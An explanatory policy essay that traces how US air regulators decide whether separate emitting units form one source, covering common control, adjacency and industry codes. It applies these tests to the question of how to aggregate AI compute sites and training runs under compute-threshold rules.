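# Single-source determinations under the US Clean Air Act as a model for aggregating compute sites

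## What a single-source determination decides

The Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, works largely through permits. The heaviest permit duties fall on sites whose emissions reach a set number of tons a year. Suppose the threshold is 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and a company runs two units, one emitting 60 tons and the other 55. If the units are separate sources, neither reaches the threshold, so the company needs no major-source permit. If they are one source, the same emissions total 115 tons, and the company does need one. Air regulators call the decision about whether units are one source or separate sources a source determination.

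The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, settled the basic test in 1980. Regulators add units together when they are under common control, on the same or neighboring land, and in the same industry. Rules on artificial intelligence may need a similar test. Some of them apply, or would apply, once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers now train single AI models across several data centers, so someone has to decide which data centers to add together. Regulators have more than forty years of experience with a similar question under air law, but it applies only by analogy because EPA wrote its test for smokestacks.

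### Thresholds and what crossing them requires

A stationary source is any building, structure, facility or installation that emits a regulated air pollutant. A major source is a stationary source, or a group that regulators count as one, whose emissions reach a legal threshold in tons per year. Regulators count each pollutant separately, so they would not add 60 tons of nitrogen oxides to 55 tons of sulfur dioxide. They use the source's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit given its design and any enforceable limits on its operation. Its actual emissions may be much lower.

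Every major source must hold a permit under Title V, which Congress added to the Act in 1990. The general threshold for a major source is 100 tons a year of any regulated pollutant, according to the program's *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA*, a 2012 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a gas producer in Michigan, explains that the permit sets down the emission limits, monitoring duties and compliance schedules that keep a source within the rest of the Act. The permit does not impose new pollution controls of its own.

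New Source Review (NSR) applies earlier, before anyone builds or substantially changes a major source, and is more demanding. In areas that meet the national air standards, NSR takes the form of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), which is meant to stop clean air from getting much worse. The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* sets a threshold of 100 tons for a list of mostly heavy industries, including petroleum refineries, cement plants, steel mills and large fossil-fuel power plants, and 250 tons for everything else. The D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1979) traces these thresholds to a compromise in Congress. The Senate had written the list, the House had written a catch-all for any source, and the conference committee kept both but raised the House figure from 100 tons to 250.

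A company whose project crosses the PSD threshold may not start construction until it holds a permit. To get one, it must analyze the air at the proposed site, show that the new emissions will not push pollution past the increase the law allows there, and meet an emission limit called "best available control technology". The permitting agency sets this limit case by case, based on the largest reduction it judges achievable after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would loosen the ban on early construction slightly by letting companies build non-emitting parts of a project before the permit arrives.

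Thresholds fall where the air is already poor. In areas that fail the ozone standard, a source of nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds is major at 100 tons if the area's rating is "Marginal" or "Moderate", at 50 if it is "Serious", at 25 if it is "Severe" and at 10 if it is "Extreme". The same pair of units therefore fares differently from place to place and from industry to industry:

| Setting | Threshold (tons a year) | Two sources, 60 and 55 tons | One source, 115 tons |
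|---|---|---|---|
| Title V, general threshold | 100 | Neither is major | Major |
| PSD, listed industry | 100 | Neither is major | Major |
| PSD, any other industry | 250 | Neither is major | Not major |
| "Serious" ozone area | 50 | Both are major | Major |

The source determination affects whether the owner needs a major-source permit only in the first two rows, where each unit is below the threshold but the units' total reaches it.

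The permitting authority, usually a state or local air agency with an EPA-approved program, makes the decision. EPA decides where no such program exists, as on the tribal land where most of the Michigan company's wells stood. Authorities decide case by case, based on the record, and have some freedom in how they interpret the test. *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), a memorandum from the acting head of EPA's air office, encouraged agencies with approved programs to follow EPA's interpretation but did not require them to. Two states can therefore reach different answers on similar facts.

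### What the court asked for

The test goes back to the *Alabama Power* litigation. In 1978 EPA defined a source, for PSD purposes, as any structure, building, facility, equipment, installation or operation, "or combination thereof", on contiguous or adjacent properties and with a common owner or operator. Contiguous properties touch, while adjacent properties only need to be near each other, and how near is disputed. Industry groups sued because they feared that EPA could apply wording this broad to every kind of productive enterprise, from mining and forestry to trains and ships.

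The D.C. Circuit agreed with them on the wording. Congress had defined a stationary source as a building, structure, facility or installation, and EPA had no authority to add "equipment", "operation" or "combination thereof" to that list.

The industry groups lost their larger argument, that Congress meant PSD to cover individual process facilities, with no grouping by nearness or ownership. The Act's list of major emitters names fourteen kinds of "plants", and a plant is a collection of units that people refer to by one name. The court accepted that a whole plant could be a source. It told EPA to redefine the four nouns to group industrial activities, where appropriate, "according to considerations such as proximity and ownership". The words "such as" allowed EPA to add other considerations, which it soon did.

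The judges also wanted EPA to give explicit notice of whether a source could include the unloading of ships at marine terminals, and whether it could include "long-line" operations such as pipelines, railroads and transmission lines. Companies in those businesses could not tell from the 1978 text whether PSD applied to them. For example, a pipeline may have a single owner and run unbroken across several states, so someone reading the text literally could treat all its pumping stations as one source.

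### The three criteria of 1980

EPA's first idea, in September 1979, was to keep nearness and control as the only criteria. Its account of what happened next is in the Federal Register (1980), the government's daily journal of rules. Many companies objected that the definition would lump together activities that merely happened to share a site and an owner. Their examples included a uranium mill and an oil field, and a refinery with a service station, a research laboratory, a fertilizer factory and a pesticide factory. Hardly anyone would call either collection a plant. EPA conceded the point and added a criterion. Since August 1980, polluting activities have formed one source for PSD purposes only if they:

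1. belong to the same industrial grouping, which means that they share the first two digits of their Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code, a federal numbering scheme for lines of business;
2. stand on the same property, or on properties that are contiguous or adjacent to each other; and
3. have one person in control of them all, or several persons who are themselves under common control.

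The Sixth Circuit, applying the same criteria under Title V, said that activities that fail any one of them remain separate sources and regulators may not add up their emissions. The 60-ton and 55-ton units could have the same owner and sit side by side but still be two sources if one belonged to a paper mill and the other to a farm.

EPA took three limits from the court's ruling. The definition had to serve the purposes of PSD, stay within the ordinary meaning of the four nouns, and approximate what EPA called a "common sense notion of 'plant'". *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA* (Bumpers and Williams, 2013) treats that last phrase as a directive from the court, and so does Idsal, but the wording is EPA's own gloss. In a preliminary opinion of June 1979 the judges had spoken of "common sense industrial groupings", and their final opinion required EPA to treat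 a plant as a source. The difference matters because the phrase does not settle cases. People call a set of buildings a plant both because the buildings stand together and because they work together, and common sense does not tell us which reason matters more when only one applies.

EPA answered the court's question about long lines with examples. It would not treat all the pumping stations on a multistate pipeline as one source. One commenter had asked about a surface coal mine and an electrical generator 20 miles apart, connected by a railroad, with a single owner for all three. EPA would not combine those either, because they were too far apart and because mining and power generation have different two-digit codes. The agency was "unable to say precisely" how far apart was too far in general, and it left the matter to case-by-case decisions. The lack of a general limit led to disputes,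 and Bumpers and Williams single out "adjacent" as the one of the three criteria that the oil and gas industry and its regulators fought over.

EPA said a marine terminal's source would include loading and unloading at the dock, since those activities serve the terminal directly and its operator has substantial control over when they happen. It would not include a ship's emissions on the way in or out. EPA applied the whole test here, asking whether the activity was fixed to the site, whether the dock counted as adjacent property, whether the terminal operator controlled the work, and whether the work fell under the code for water transportation. The current PSD text excludes all vessel activities.

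Otherwise the definition has barely changed. The eCFR text of July 2026 still uses the 1972 edition of the SIC manual, with its 1977 supplement, to classify plants by industry. The only large addition is a separate rule on adjacency for oil and gas sites. Title V uses the same three criteria, but with the 1987 edition of the manual.

### Why EPA left function out

In January 1980, between its first proposal and the final rule, EPA asked the public whether it should also consider functional interrelation, the degree to which sites work together as one operation, for example through a dedicated pipeline. Supporters of adding this factor wanted opposite outcomes from it.

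Some companies thought the proposed definition was too broad and treated function as an additional test for combining activities. One group suggested that EPA combine activities at a single site and under common control only if they shared the first three digits of their SIC code, depended on or affected each other's processes, and used a common raw material or made a common product. Even then, the activities would stay separate if the applicant could show that their effects on the air were entirely distinct.

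Other commenters thought the definition was too narrow and wanted EPA to group facilities by function instead of control. They described a group of independent manufacturers that planned to build one coal-burning power plant together and shut the oil-burning plants at their own factories nearby. They wanted EPA to count the new and old plants as a single source. Aggregation makes it harder for an owner to stay under a threshold, but it can help one who is already over it. PSD review of changes at an existing source applies only to a significant net increase in emissions (for sulfur dioxide, the 1980 rule set "significant" at 40 tons a year), and within one source, an owner can subtract the emissions of a boiler that closes from those of one that opens. The D.C. Circuit had upheld that kind of netting in *Alabama Power*. As part of one source with the retired oil plants, the coal plant might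 have escaped review.

EPA turned down both requests for the same two reasons. Any assessment of how activities work together would be "highly subjective", making it much harder for companies to predict whether they needed a permit. Making these assessments would also have "embroiled the Agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". EPA further objected to the manufacturers' proposal because treating a cluster of factories with different owners as one source would stretch the meaning of even the broadest of the four nouns.

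EPA still agreed that a definition should separate unrelated activities, and it took up one commenter's suggestion to do so by industrial code, which was easier because anyone can look up a code. The commenter had proposed three digits, but EPA preferred two. Two-digit groups were narrow enough to separate all the odd combinations in the comments except the fertilizer factory and the pesticide factory. They were also broad enough that regulators would seldom split a real plant into separate sources or have to argue over which group an activity belonged to.

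The code is a rough proxy for function because it records what an activity produces and little about which other activities it works with. Two factories that have no dealings with each other can share a code, while a mine and the power station that burns all its coal have different ones. EPA partly addressed this with a rule for support facilities. A unit that conveys, stores or otherwise helps to make the main product takes that product's code, whatever its own would be. But to apply the rule, a regulator has to determine what the unit is for, which inevitably brings back some of the fine-grained analysis that EPA hoped to avoid.

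Facilities count as a single source only if they meet every criterion, so adding a criterion can only make sources smaller. A fourth criterion based on function would have split some groups but could not have joined two distant sites. Function can join distant sites only if it replaces an existing criterion or regulators read it into one. EPA later read it into "adjacent", and the issue in *Summit Petroleum* was whether that word can cover sites that work together at a distance.

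### Counting computing power

Some data center developers want to generate power on site. According to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a law firm's briefing, whether a data center and the power plant beside it count as one source can determine whether their combined emissions cross the NSR thresholds. A compute rule would count computing power instead of emissions, and would need its own method for adding that up across sites.

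A compute site, in what follows, is one location that houses AI chips. A rule could set its threshold on either of two quantities. One is installed capacity, the hardware itself. Chips differ in speed, so a regulator needs a common unit; the H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, and a chip that does twice the work counts as two. The other quantity is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. To a first approximation:

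operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

The air example carries over to both. Suppose one site has 60,000 H100-equivalents and another has 55,000, and a rule applies at 100,000. Neither site reaches the threshold, though the two together have 115,000. Now suppose that all these chips work on the same model, and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, the first site performs 6 × 10^25 operations and the second 5.5 × 10^25. Under a threshold of 10^26, each site's share falls short and the run as a whole, at 1.15 × 10^26, does not. (All these figures are invented.)

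Capacity resembles potential to emit because it measures what the hardware could do, whereas operations measure what it did for one particular model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that several regulatory frameworks contain or propose thresholds based on operations. The reasoning is that the amount of computing in a training run roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be, and so how closely a government should look at it.

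One training run can span several sites through data parallelism. Each site holds its own copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. At intervals the sites combine what their copies have learned, so that all the copies match again, and then continue training. A computing job that chips at several sites carry out in this way is a joint workload. The main reason to split a run is that it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances involved.

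Distance used to be a serious obstacle because the copies had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce these exchanges, often by a factor of up to 500. Startups have used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes. These models scored below others of similar size, so the experiments show that long-distance training is possible, but not that it works as well as training in one place.

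Regulators who count site by site can miss the total in two ways. Under a capacity threshold, two sites of 60,000 and 55,000 are not counted as 115,000 unless the rule provides for adding sites together. A threshold on training operations applies to the whole run, wherever the chips are, but someone has to report the run's total. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could divide the run among several cloud companies, each of which would see a job below the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, a term that covers any splitting of computing work or hardware to keep each part under a regulatory limit. A regulator might detect it from the volume of data that passes between sites and the addresses at each end. That would be difficult unless the cloud companies shared information with one another, and a developer could disguise the pattern by synchronizing the sites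 less often.

Who controls the sites matters as well as where they are. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training in which one central organization coordinates distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on chips that many separate contributors supply, without a central coordinator. No project had fully achieved decentralised training by 2025, though some startups were aiming for it. In a distributed run, the central organization is the obvious party whose sites a regulator could add together. In a fully decentralised run, the contributors would share a workload and their compute would add up to a large total, but nobody would control more than a small part of it.

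## Common control: whose sites are counted together

Neither the Clean Air Act nor EPA's regulations define "control". This causes no difficulty when one company owns everything on a piece of land, but it does when a second company builds there or next door and contracts tie the two companies' operations together. EPA has dealt with such cases mostly in letters to state agencies, and it narrowed what counts as control in two of those letters in 2018. A compute rule would face the same difficulty whenever a developer trains a model on chips someone else owns.

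### How EPA judged control before 2018

In September 1980, a month after adopting the three criteria, EPA took guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of control. It defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting shares, contract, or otherwise". Common ownership was enough to show common control, but companies with different owners could also meet the definition.

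Over the years EPA's test for common control shifted from one company's power over another towards its influence. In 1995 EPA's regional office in Kansas City advised Iowa's air agency on new plants that open on the site of an existing major source. Companies "don't just locate on another's property and do whatever they want", the office wrote, so it presumed a control relationship whenever one company set up on another's land, unless the companies could show otherwise. It asked whether they shared managers, workers, directors, a payroll or equipment, and who was responsible for pollution control. It also asked whether the newcomer could trade with anyone else, and what would happen to one business if the other shut down. Shared management or payroll would probably make the two a single source, and enough lesser ties could do the same.

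EPA applied this approach even to a New Jersey landfill and a power company that burned gas from the landfill's decaying waste on site to make electricity. Both stood on land owned by the landfill's parent, Atlantic Pier, which had also owned some of the engines but sold its stake in them to the power company while regulators were still examining the case. EPA still found common control in its *Common Control Determination for Ocean County Landfill* (2009). The power company had no other source of fuel and had to buy all the gas that the landfill's gas supplier delivered. It could not resell gas without the supplier's consent or transfer the shares it had bought without Atlantic Pier's approval, and Atlantic Pier could demand the shares back if certain agreements expired. The two sides also shared tax credits. EPA held that the companies had not rebutted the presumption of common control,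 without weighing these ties against signs of independence, and later defended the presumption in court as reasonable.

A contract could matter as much as land in deciding common control. In Colorado, EPA treated the supply contract between the Coors brewery and TriGen, the power plant that served it, as "persuasive evidence of common control". The brewery also burned off its own fumes in TriGen's boilers, which EPA took as further evidence. EPA also counted two Colorado power plants together. They had some owners and managers in common, and the existing plant had agreed to buy everything the new one generated. According to ELR's case summary *Public Serv. Co. of Colo. v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to that decision.

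### The Meadowbrook letter

Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania that would turn landfill gas into pipeline-quality natural gas. The Keystone landfill next door was to be its first supplier, sending gas through a pipe that each company would own up to an agreed point. Neither company owned any part of the other, and they shared no staff, managers or equipment. Keystone kept enough flares to burn all its gas if Meadowbrook stopped taking it. Meadowbrook had the right to buy all the gas but no duty to take more than it could process, and it was looking for other suppliers. The sites touched and had the same two-digit industrial code, so whether they counted as a single source depended only on whether they were under common control.

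In what lawyers now call the Meadowbrook letter, EPA (2018) admitted that its precedents could support either answer on whether Meadowbrook and Keystone were under common control. Keystone would normally rely on Meadowbrook to dispose of its gas, and the amount of gas it sent would affect how much Meadowbrook produced and emitted. EPA had previously found common control based on such ties. But neither company depended entirely on the other, and EPA's reasoning in a similar 2002 Virginia case had weighed against finding common control. EPA concluded that the test itself was at fault and replaced it with a narrower, two-part test.

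The first part concerns how strong the power must be. One company controls another only if it can dictate the outcome of the other's decisions, leaving it no independent choice. Ownership, a chain of command or a contract can confer this power, and so can a practical situation that leaves the other company only one course of action. Influence is not enough. EPA gave the example of a company that must accept and process all of another's raw material. That duty affects how much the company emits, but it is still independent if it decides for itself how to run its equipment and whether to expand.

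Under the second part, the power must cover decisions that could determine whether an air permit requirement applies to the other company, or whether the other company complies. Examples are decisions to build or modify polluting equipment, to run it in a certain way, to install pollution controls, or to monitor and report emissions. A company that provides security guards for its neighbor's plant as well as its own has some power over the neighbor, but not over decisions of this kind.

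EPA thereby dropped both the "ability to influence" test and the practice of inferring control from dependence. It would still consider whether one facility supports another, but under the industrial-code criterion. Besides the inconsistent results, EPA gave practical reasons for the change. If the landfill and Meadowbrook's plant were one source, a landfill official might have to certify that the plant complied with its permit, at the risk of criminal liability, without access to the plant or its records. A company planning new equipment might have to account for five years of its neighbor's emission changes. Each company could also be liable for violations it could not prevent.

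On these facts, EPA considered the two sites separate sources. Meadowbrook could force Keystone to use its flares by refusing gas, and EPA conceded that this was arguably a form of control. But Keystone ran the flares itself and could comply with the law without Meadowbrook's help. EPA treated Keystone's hold over Meadowbrook's gas supply as influence rather than control. EPA based this view on Meadowbrook's own description of an agreement that the companies could still revise, and it left the final decision to Pennsylvania.

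### The Ameresco letter

Wisconsin soon tried to apply the new test and found common control. A company called Ameresco ran a power station on the grounds of a landfill in Janesville. The landfill collected its gas, and Ameresco cleaned and compressed it before burning it in three engines. The landfill was about to expand, which would bring it under a newer federal standard that made its owner responsible for monitoring the cleaning equipment. Since Ameresco operated that equipment, its actions could determine whether the landfill complied. Wisconsin reasoned that this was control in the Meadowbrook sense, so the landfill and the power station were one source.

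EPA (2018) accepted the premise in its October 2018 reply but not the conclusion. Its regulations cover activities under the control of "the same person (or persons under common control)", and EPA pointed out that "control" has a different meaning in each half of the phrase. A person can control an activity, such as cleaning gas, but two persons are under common control only if something controls the persons themselves. If so, a regulator counts together everything that either of them does. EPA gave the example of two independent manufacturers that share a wastewater plant to save money. Both have some control over the plant, but it would be odd to treat their factories as a single source for that reason.

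To decide whether persons were under common control, EPA looked for direction from "a central, unified position", such as a parent company's direction of its subsidiary. Two companies might also be under common control, even without a corporate link, if one controlled a substantial part of the other's relevant operations, but control over one small shared activity would not be enough. Ameresco's station stood on the landfill's land. The Kansas City office had presumed control in that situation in 1995, but EPA did not apply the presumption to Ameresco.

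Both companies partly controlled the remaining piece, the cleaning equipment. Counting it in both sources would count its emissions twice. An increase could push both companies over a threshold, a reduction could help both stay under one, and the equipment might have to meet conflicting requirements. EPA therefore decided to assign every shared activity to a single controller. Here it suggested the landfill, because the federal standard already made the landfill's owner responsible for the gas up to the end of treatment.

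### Whether the letters still stand

Both letters remain in use as guidance. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page for developers and permitting agencies, still linked to them as of its October 1, 2026 update. EPA's *Single Source Determination*, an index of past letters last updated in March 2026, marks some entries as withdrawn or vacated, but neither of these two. Both were also in the index on January 19, 2025, the last full day of the Biden administration, so they had survived the one change of administration between 2018 and that date.

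However, EPA cautions that letters in the index may not reflect its current views. The letters also do not bind state and local agencies, which issue most air permits for data centers.

Older findings of common control also remain in force. The chemical company Eastman shares a site in Virginia with two other companies, Arkema and Solenis, and EPA had advised in 2004 and 2009 that the three were one source. Eastman asked EPA to reverse this under the Meadowbrook test. EPA (2020) declined because the facts had not changed and it did not think a new policy was reason enough to reopen an old decision. Two sites with identical contracts can therefore be treated differently depending on when a regulator first looked at them.

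### Separation by contract

An obvious objection to the narrow test is that companies can write their contracts to avoid common control. Mondaq's legal commentary *EPA Modifies Source Determination Test, Narrows Common Control Criteria* (2018) predicted that the landfill and the gas plant in Pennsylvania would now "escape regulation" under NSR or Title V. That goes too far, since the Keystone landfill already had a Title V permit and would keep it. Meadowbrook gained the right to have its gas plant judged on its own emissions.

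The New Jersey case strengthens the objection. The power company there had to buy all the gas delivered to it, whereas Meadowbrook only expected to buy all of Keystone's. Both arrangements send a landfill's gas to the plant next door, and the difference in purchase terms does not make the air any cleaner. After 2018, even a duty to buy all the gas does not amount to control. EPA warned in a footnote to the Meadowbrook letter against using the new approach to split a source artificially and evade major-source status, but it did not explain how a regulator should tell an artificial split from a genuine one.

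Defenders of the narrow test can answer that the old one was unpredictable, and EPA's own account of its precedents supports them. A company could not know in advance whether a supply contract would make it responsible for its supplier. This is a good argument against treating every close business relationship as control, but a weaker one against the presumption, which at least made clear who had to prove what. A regulator could presume control where companies share a site and let them rebut it by showing that each makes its own decisions about emissions. EPA did not consider that combination in either letter.

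Whether nearby sites are counted together matters to data center developers. The law firm briefing *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (Gibson Dunn, 2025) says that EPA's page explains, among other things, how to keep nearby sites' emissions from being counted together. In July 2026 three advocacy groups, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen, gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio. They allege that the developers split one major source, made up of two gas-fired power plants and 151 diesel generators, across several minor-source permits. *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (WilmerHale, 2026) says such challenges are most likely where a data center and its power plant share a location, were developed together or depend on each other economically. Under the Meadowbrook test, economic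 dependence would not be enough to establish common control. If the plant and the data center had separate owners, the groups would need to show that one could dictate the other's decisions about emissions.

The same gap appears in the *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. The letter concerns a planned gas plant that would serve only a neighboring data center with a different owner. Earthjustice argues that the plant would count as the data center's support facility. If so, the two would share an industrial code, but a regulator would still have to find common control to treat them as one source.

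### Which decisions matter at a compute site

Several companies may be involved in one compute site. One owns the building, and another may own the chips. A cloud provider operates the chips and rents out computing time. A tenant holds a contract for space or computing time, which it may use itself or pass on. A model developer decides what to train. If one company does all of this, control is as easy to determine as it is for a factory with a single owner.

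When the roles are split, a regulator who borrowed EPA's approach would first ask which decisions determine whether the compute rule applies. If the threshold is on installed capacity, those are decisions to add or remove chips. If it is on training operations, they are decisions about which chips work on the training run, for how long, and whether distant sites synchronize their copies of the model. The same test can therefore find different companies to be in control, depending on which threshold the rule uses.

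| Company | What it typically decides | Controls installed capacity? | Controls the training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Space, electricity, access | No, but can limit it | No, but can interrupt it |
| Chip owner | How many chips to install or remove | Yes | Only if it also chooses the work |
| Cloud provider | Which customers get which chips | Yes, if it buys the chips | Usually not, but can refuse or stop a job |
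| Tenant | Whether to use its share or pass it on | Only if it installs its own chips | Yes, if it chooses the work |
| Model developer | The training code, schedule and synchronization | No, unless it owns the chips | Yes |

The building owner resembles the supplier in EPA's raw-material example. The owner can limit how much computing the tenant does by limiting its electricity, but the tenant still decides how to use the power it gets. A cloud provider that can stop a customer's training run by cutting off service, but can't direct the run, resembles Meadowbrook, which could refuse Keystone's gas but could not run Keystone's flares.

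Who has control depends largely on what the compute rule requires. If it requires someone to halt a dangerous run when the government orders it, compliance depends on the power to stop a job, which the cloud provider has. If the rule instead requires safety tests on the finished model, only the developer can ensure that they happen.

### One developer with three landlords, and one cloud company with forty customers

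Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a developer rents 40,000 at each of three sites. A different company owns each site and its chips. If a regulator groups the sites by owner, it finds three separate holdings of 40,000, all below the threshold, and does not count the developer because it owns no chips. If the regulator instead groups them by who has power over the workload, it finds one developer directing 120,000.

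A threshold of 10^26 training operations gives the same contrast. With the chip speed and running time of the earlier example, each site performs 4 × 10^25 operations and the whole run 1.2 × 10^26. (These figures are invented too.)

EPA's approach before 2018 would have suited this case badly. The developer works on other companies' property, so a regulator would presume a control relationship between it and each of its three landlords. If that put all four companies under common control, the regulator would have to count everything else the landlords own, including chips they rent to the developer's competitors. Following the Ameresco letter could avoid this. The developer controls only its own training work at each site, so only the chips doing that work count towards its total. If one landlord has 90,000 H100-equivalents at its site and rents 40,000 of them to the developer, the other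 50,000 stay out of the developer's total.

Suppose a cloud company owns four sites with 30,000 H100-equivalents each and rents them in equal shares to forty unrelated customers. Counting by ownership gives a single holding of 120,000, which is above the threshold, while counting by power over the workload gives forty holdings of 3,000. None of the customers could train a model anywhere near the size the rule is meant to catch.

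| | Grouped by ownership | Grouped by power over the workload |
|---|---|---|
| One developer renting at three sites with three owners | Three groups of 40,000, none above the threshold | One group of 120,000, above the threshold |
| One cloud company with four sites and forty customers | One group of 120,000, above the threshold | Forty groups of 3,000, none above the threshold |

For finding large training runs, grouping by workload works better in both cases. Grouping by ownership misses the developer's run and counts together the sites of a cloud company whose customers are all small. But a government might also want to know where a large run *could* happen. The cloud company could let its contracts lapse and give all 120,000 to one customer, or use them itself. Air law counts potential to emit for a similar reason, and a capacity rule on that model would count the cloud company's four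 sites together.

A rule could use both tests, but some chips would appear in two totals, once under their owner and once under the developer who uses them. In the Ameresco letter, EPA rejected double-counting because two sources would bear, or benefit from, the same emissions. In computing, the harm from double-counting depends on what the rule requires of each company. If the owner only registers its hardware and the developer only reports its training run, the overlap does little harm because the regulator gets different information from each. If both need a license for the same chips, the regulator has to choose between them, and could follow EPA in choosing the company that the law already holds responsible for the activity.

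Grouping by workload also depends on the customers being unrelated. If one person controlled thirty-five of the forty customers, that person would direct 105,000 H100-equivalents, and the cloud company might not know unless it checked its customers' identities.

### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Subsidiaries are the easier problem. If the developer with three landlords signed each rental contract through a different subsidiary, the three shares of 40,000 would still add up to 120,000, because a parent company can ordinarily tell its subsidiaries what to do. EPA named the parent-subsidiary relationship as a form of control in both 2018 letters.

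Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, are harder because their purpose may be to hide who is in charge. By 1995, the Kansas City office had seen a similar case, in which a company set up an "unrelated" corporation in the middle of its own property so that the land on either side looked like separate sites. Regulators found that the original company's president controlled those sites, and they disallowed the split. The office recommended checking contracts, leases and a commercial database of corporate relationships. The Meadowbrook test should lead to the same result, since the president could dictate what happened on every part of the land. Shared directors or a shared payroll no longer establish control by themselves, but investigators can still use them as leads.

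The same office warned that a company might use short-term contracts to create separate operating companies, get two minor-source permits and merge the operations later. It suggested a permit condition requiring notice of any merger, and an investigation if one followed within, say, two years. But the training run in the example takes only 29 days, so separate companies could pool their chips, finish a model and separate again before a yearly report was due. A notice requirement would have to apply before the run began.

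Neither letter offers a good answer for independent companies that choose to work together. Suppose three developers, each with 40,000 H100-equivalents, agree to train one model, and each can leave whenever it likes. None of them dictates anything to the others, so under the Meadowbrook test they are three separate groups, and the server that combines their results is at most a shared activity to assign to one of them. The answer changes if their contract lets one developer set the training code and schedule for all three, because that developer then directs the whole workload. Lawyers could avoid that result by giving every partner a right to refuse that nobody expects it to use. A rule could close the gap by counting the joint workload, whoever controls it, but it would then have to specify which of the three developers must report the run.

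## Industrial grouping: which activities are counted together

Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) codes are easy to look up, but applying them to a real site takes judgment, mostly because of the exception for activities that support another business. This exception matters for data centers with their own power plants, and a compute rule would need a similar one.

### Two digits and a primary activity

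An SIC code has four digits, and each digit after the first two narrows the class. In the code for data processing, 7374, the first two digits stand for business services, and the third narrows that to services dealing with computers. The Clean Air Act test uses only the first two digits, which identify what the SIC manual calls a "major group". States often copy the federal wording, as New Mexico did in the rule quoted in the New Mexico Environment Department's *Single Source Determination Guidance* (2017).

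Major groups are broad, and their boundaries can look arbitrary. Extracting natural gas falls in group 13, but moving it by long-distance pipeline falls in group 49, according to EPA's 2016 rule *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas*. Group 49 also includes power stations and landfills, so a landfill matches a power station even though a gas well does not match the pipeline it feeds.

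A site with several activities gets the code of its primary activity, the one that yields its principal product or service. A steelworks may have a laboratory, a repair shop and a boiler house, but all of it belongs to group 33, primary metals. The air rules still use these codes, although EPA noted in its 2016 rule that the government no longer updates them and has replaced them with a six-digit system.

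### Activities that support another business

Under EPA's 1980 support rule, units that "assist in the production of the principal product" take that product's industry code. A unit that supports two separate businesses is grouped with the one that relies on it more. Regulators have often applied the rule by treating an activity as a support facility if at least half of its output goes to the main business.

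The federal definition contains no such figure, and the two versions can give different results. Suppose a boiler plant sends 70 percent of its steam to a paper mill and 30 percent to a small chemical works. By share of output, it belongs with the mill. But if the mill has other boilers and the chemical works has none, the chemical works relies on the plant more heavily, so a test based on reliance would group the plant with the chemical works.

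The result also depends on what a regulator counts as output. In July 1997 EPA's Chicago office advised Ohio about LTV Steel in Cleveland, which sold its slag, the stony waste of steelmaking, to Stein and Allega, two companies on its property. They processed the slag into aggregates, which they sold to other companies. EPA looked at the service they provided to LTV, which could not lawfully make steel without removing its slag. Stein and Allega took all of it. A regulator who looked only at sales would have found no support, because none of the aggregates went back to LTV.

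EPA did not need the support rule in Cleveland, since the three companies already had the same two-digit industry code. It had also found common control, because the two processors depended entirely on their contracts with LTV. But it also cited the support relationship as an independent reason to treat all three as one source. That goes further than the 1980 rule, under which support only determines which industry an activity belongs to. Under the Meadowbrook letter, a support relationship no longer makes up for a lack of common control.

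The rule worked as intended in Kentucky, where Gallatin Steel sent all its slag to a neighboring Heckett MultiServ plant that processed no other company's slag. In 2001 EPA's headquarters put the two in the same industrial grouping without establishing whether their codes matched, which would have made no difference because Heckett's plant supported the steel mill.

EPA (1997) took the rule furthest in its advice to Utah about Great Salt Lake Minerals. A 21.5-mile underwater channel connected the company's plant to its pump station across the lake. The Harris Chemical Group had told regulators that the station only helped move brine and had no production function. EPA took this as proof that the station was a support facility. SIC codes classify economic activities, and the station had no economic activity of its own, so it could only be part of the plant. EPA conceded that its advice was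 "somewhat in conflict" with its 1980 remark that 20 miles was too far apart to be one source, and called the operation one of a kind.

### A data center and its power plant

In a July 2026 memorandum, EPA uses the example of the gas plant in Earthjustice's letter, which would generate about 500 megawatts and is planned to serve only the data center next door. A power plant's code is 4911, in group 49. A data center's is normally 7374, in group 73, although one that serves only its owner, such as a bank, might take the owner's code. The two would therefore be separate sources, even if one company owned both, were it not for the support rule. Under that rule, the plant takes the data center's code because all its output goes there, so whether the two are a single source depends on control and location.

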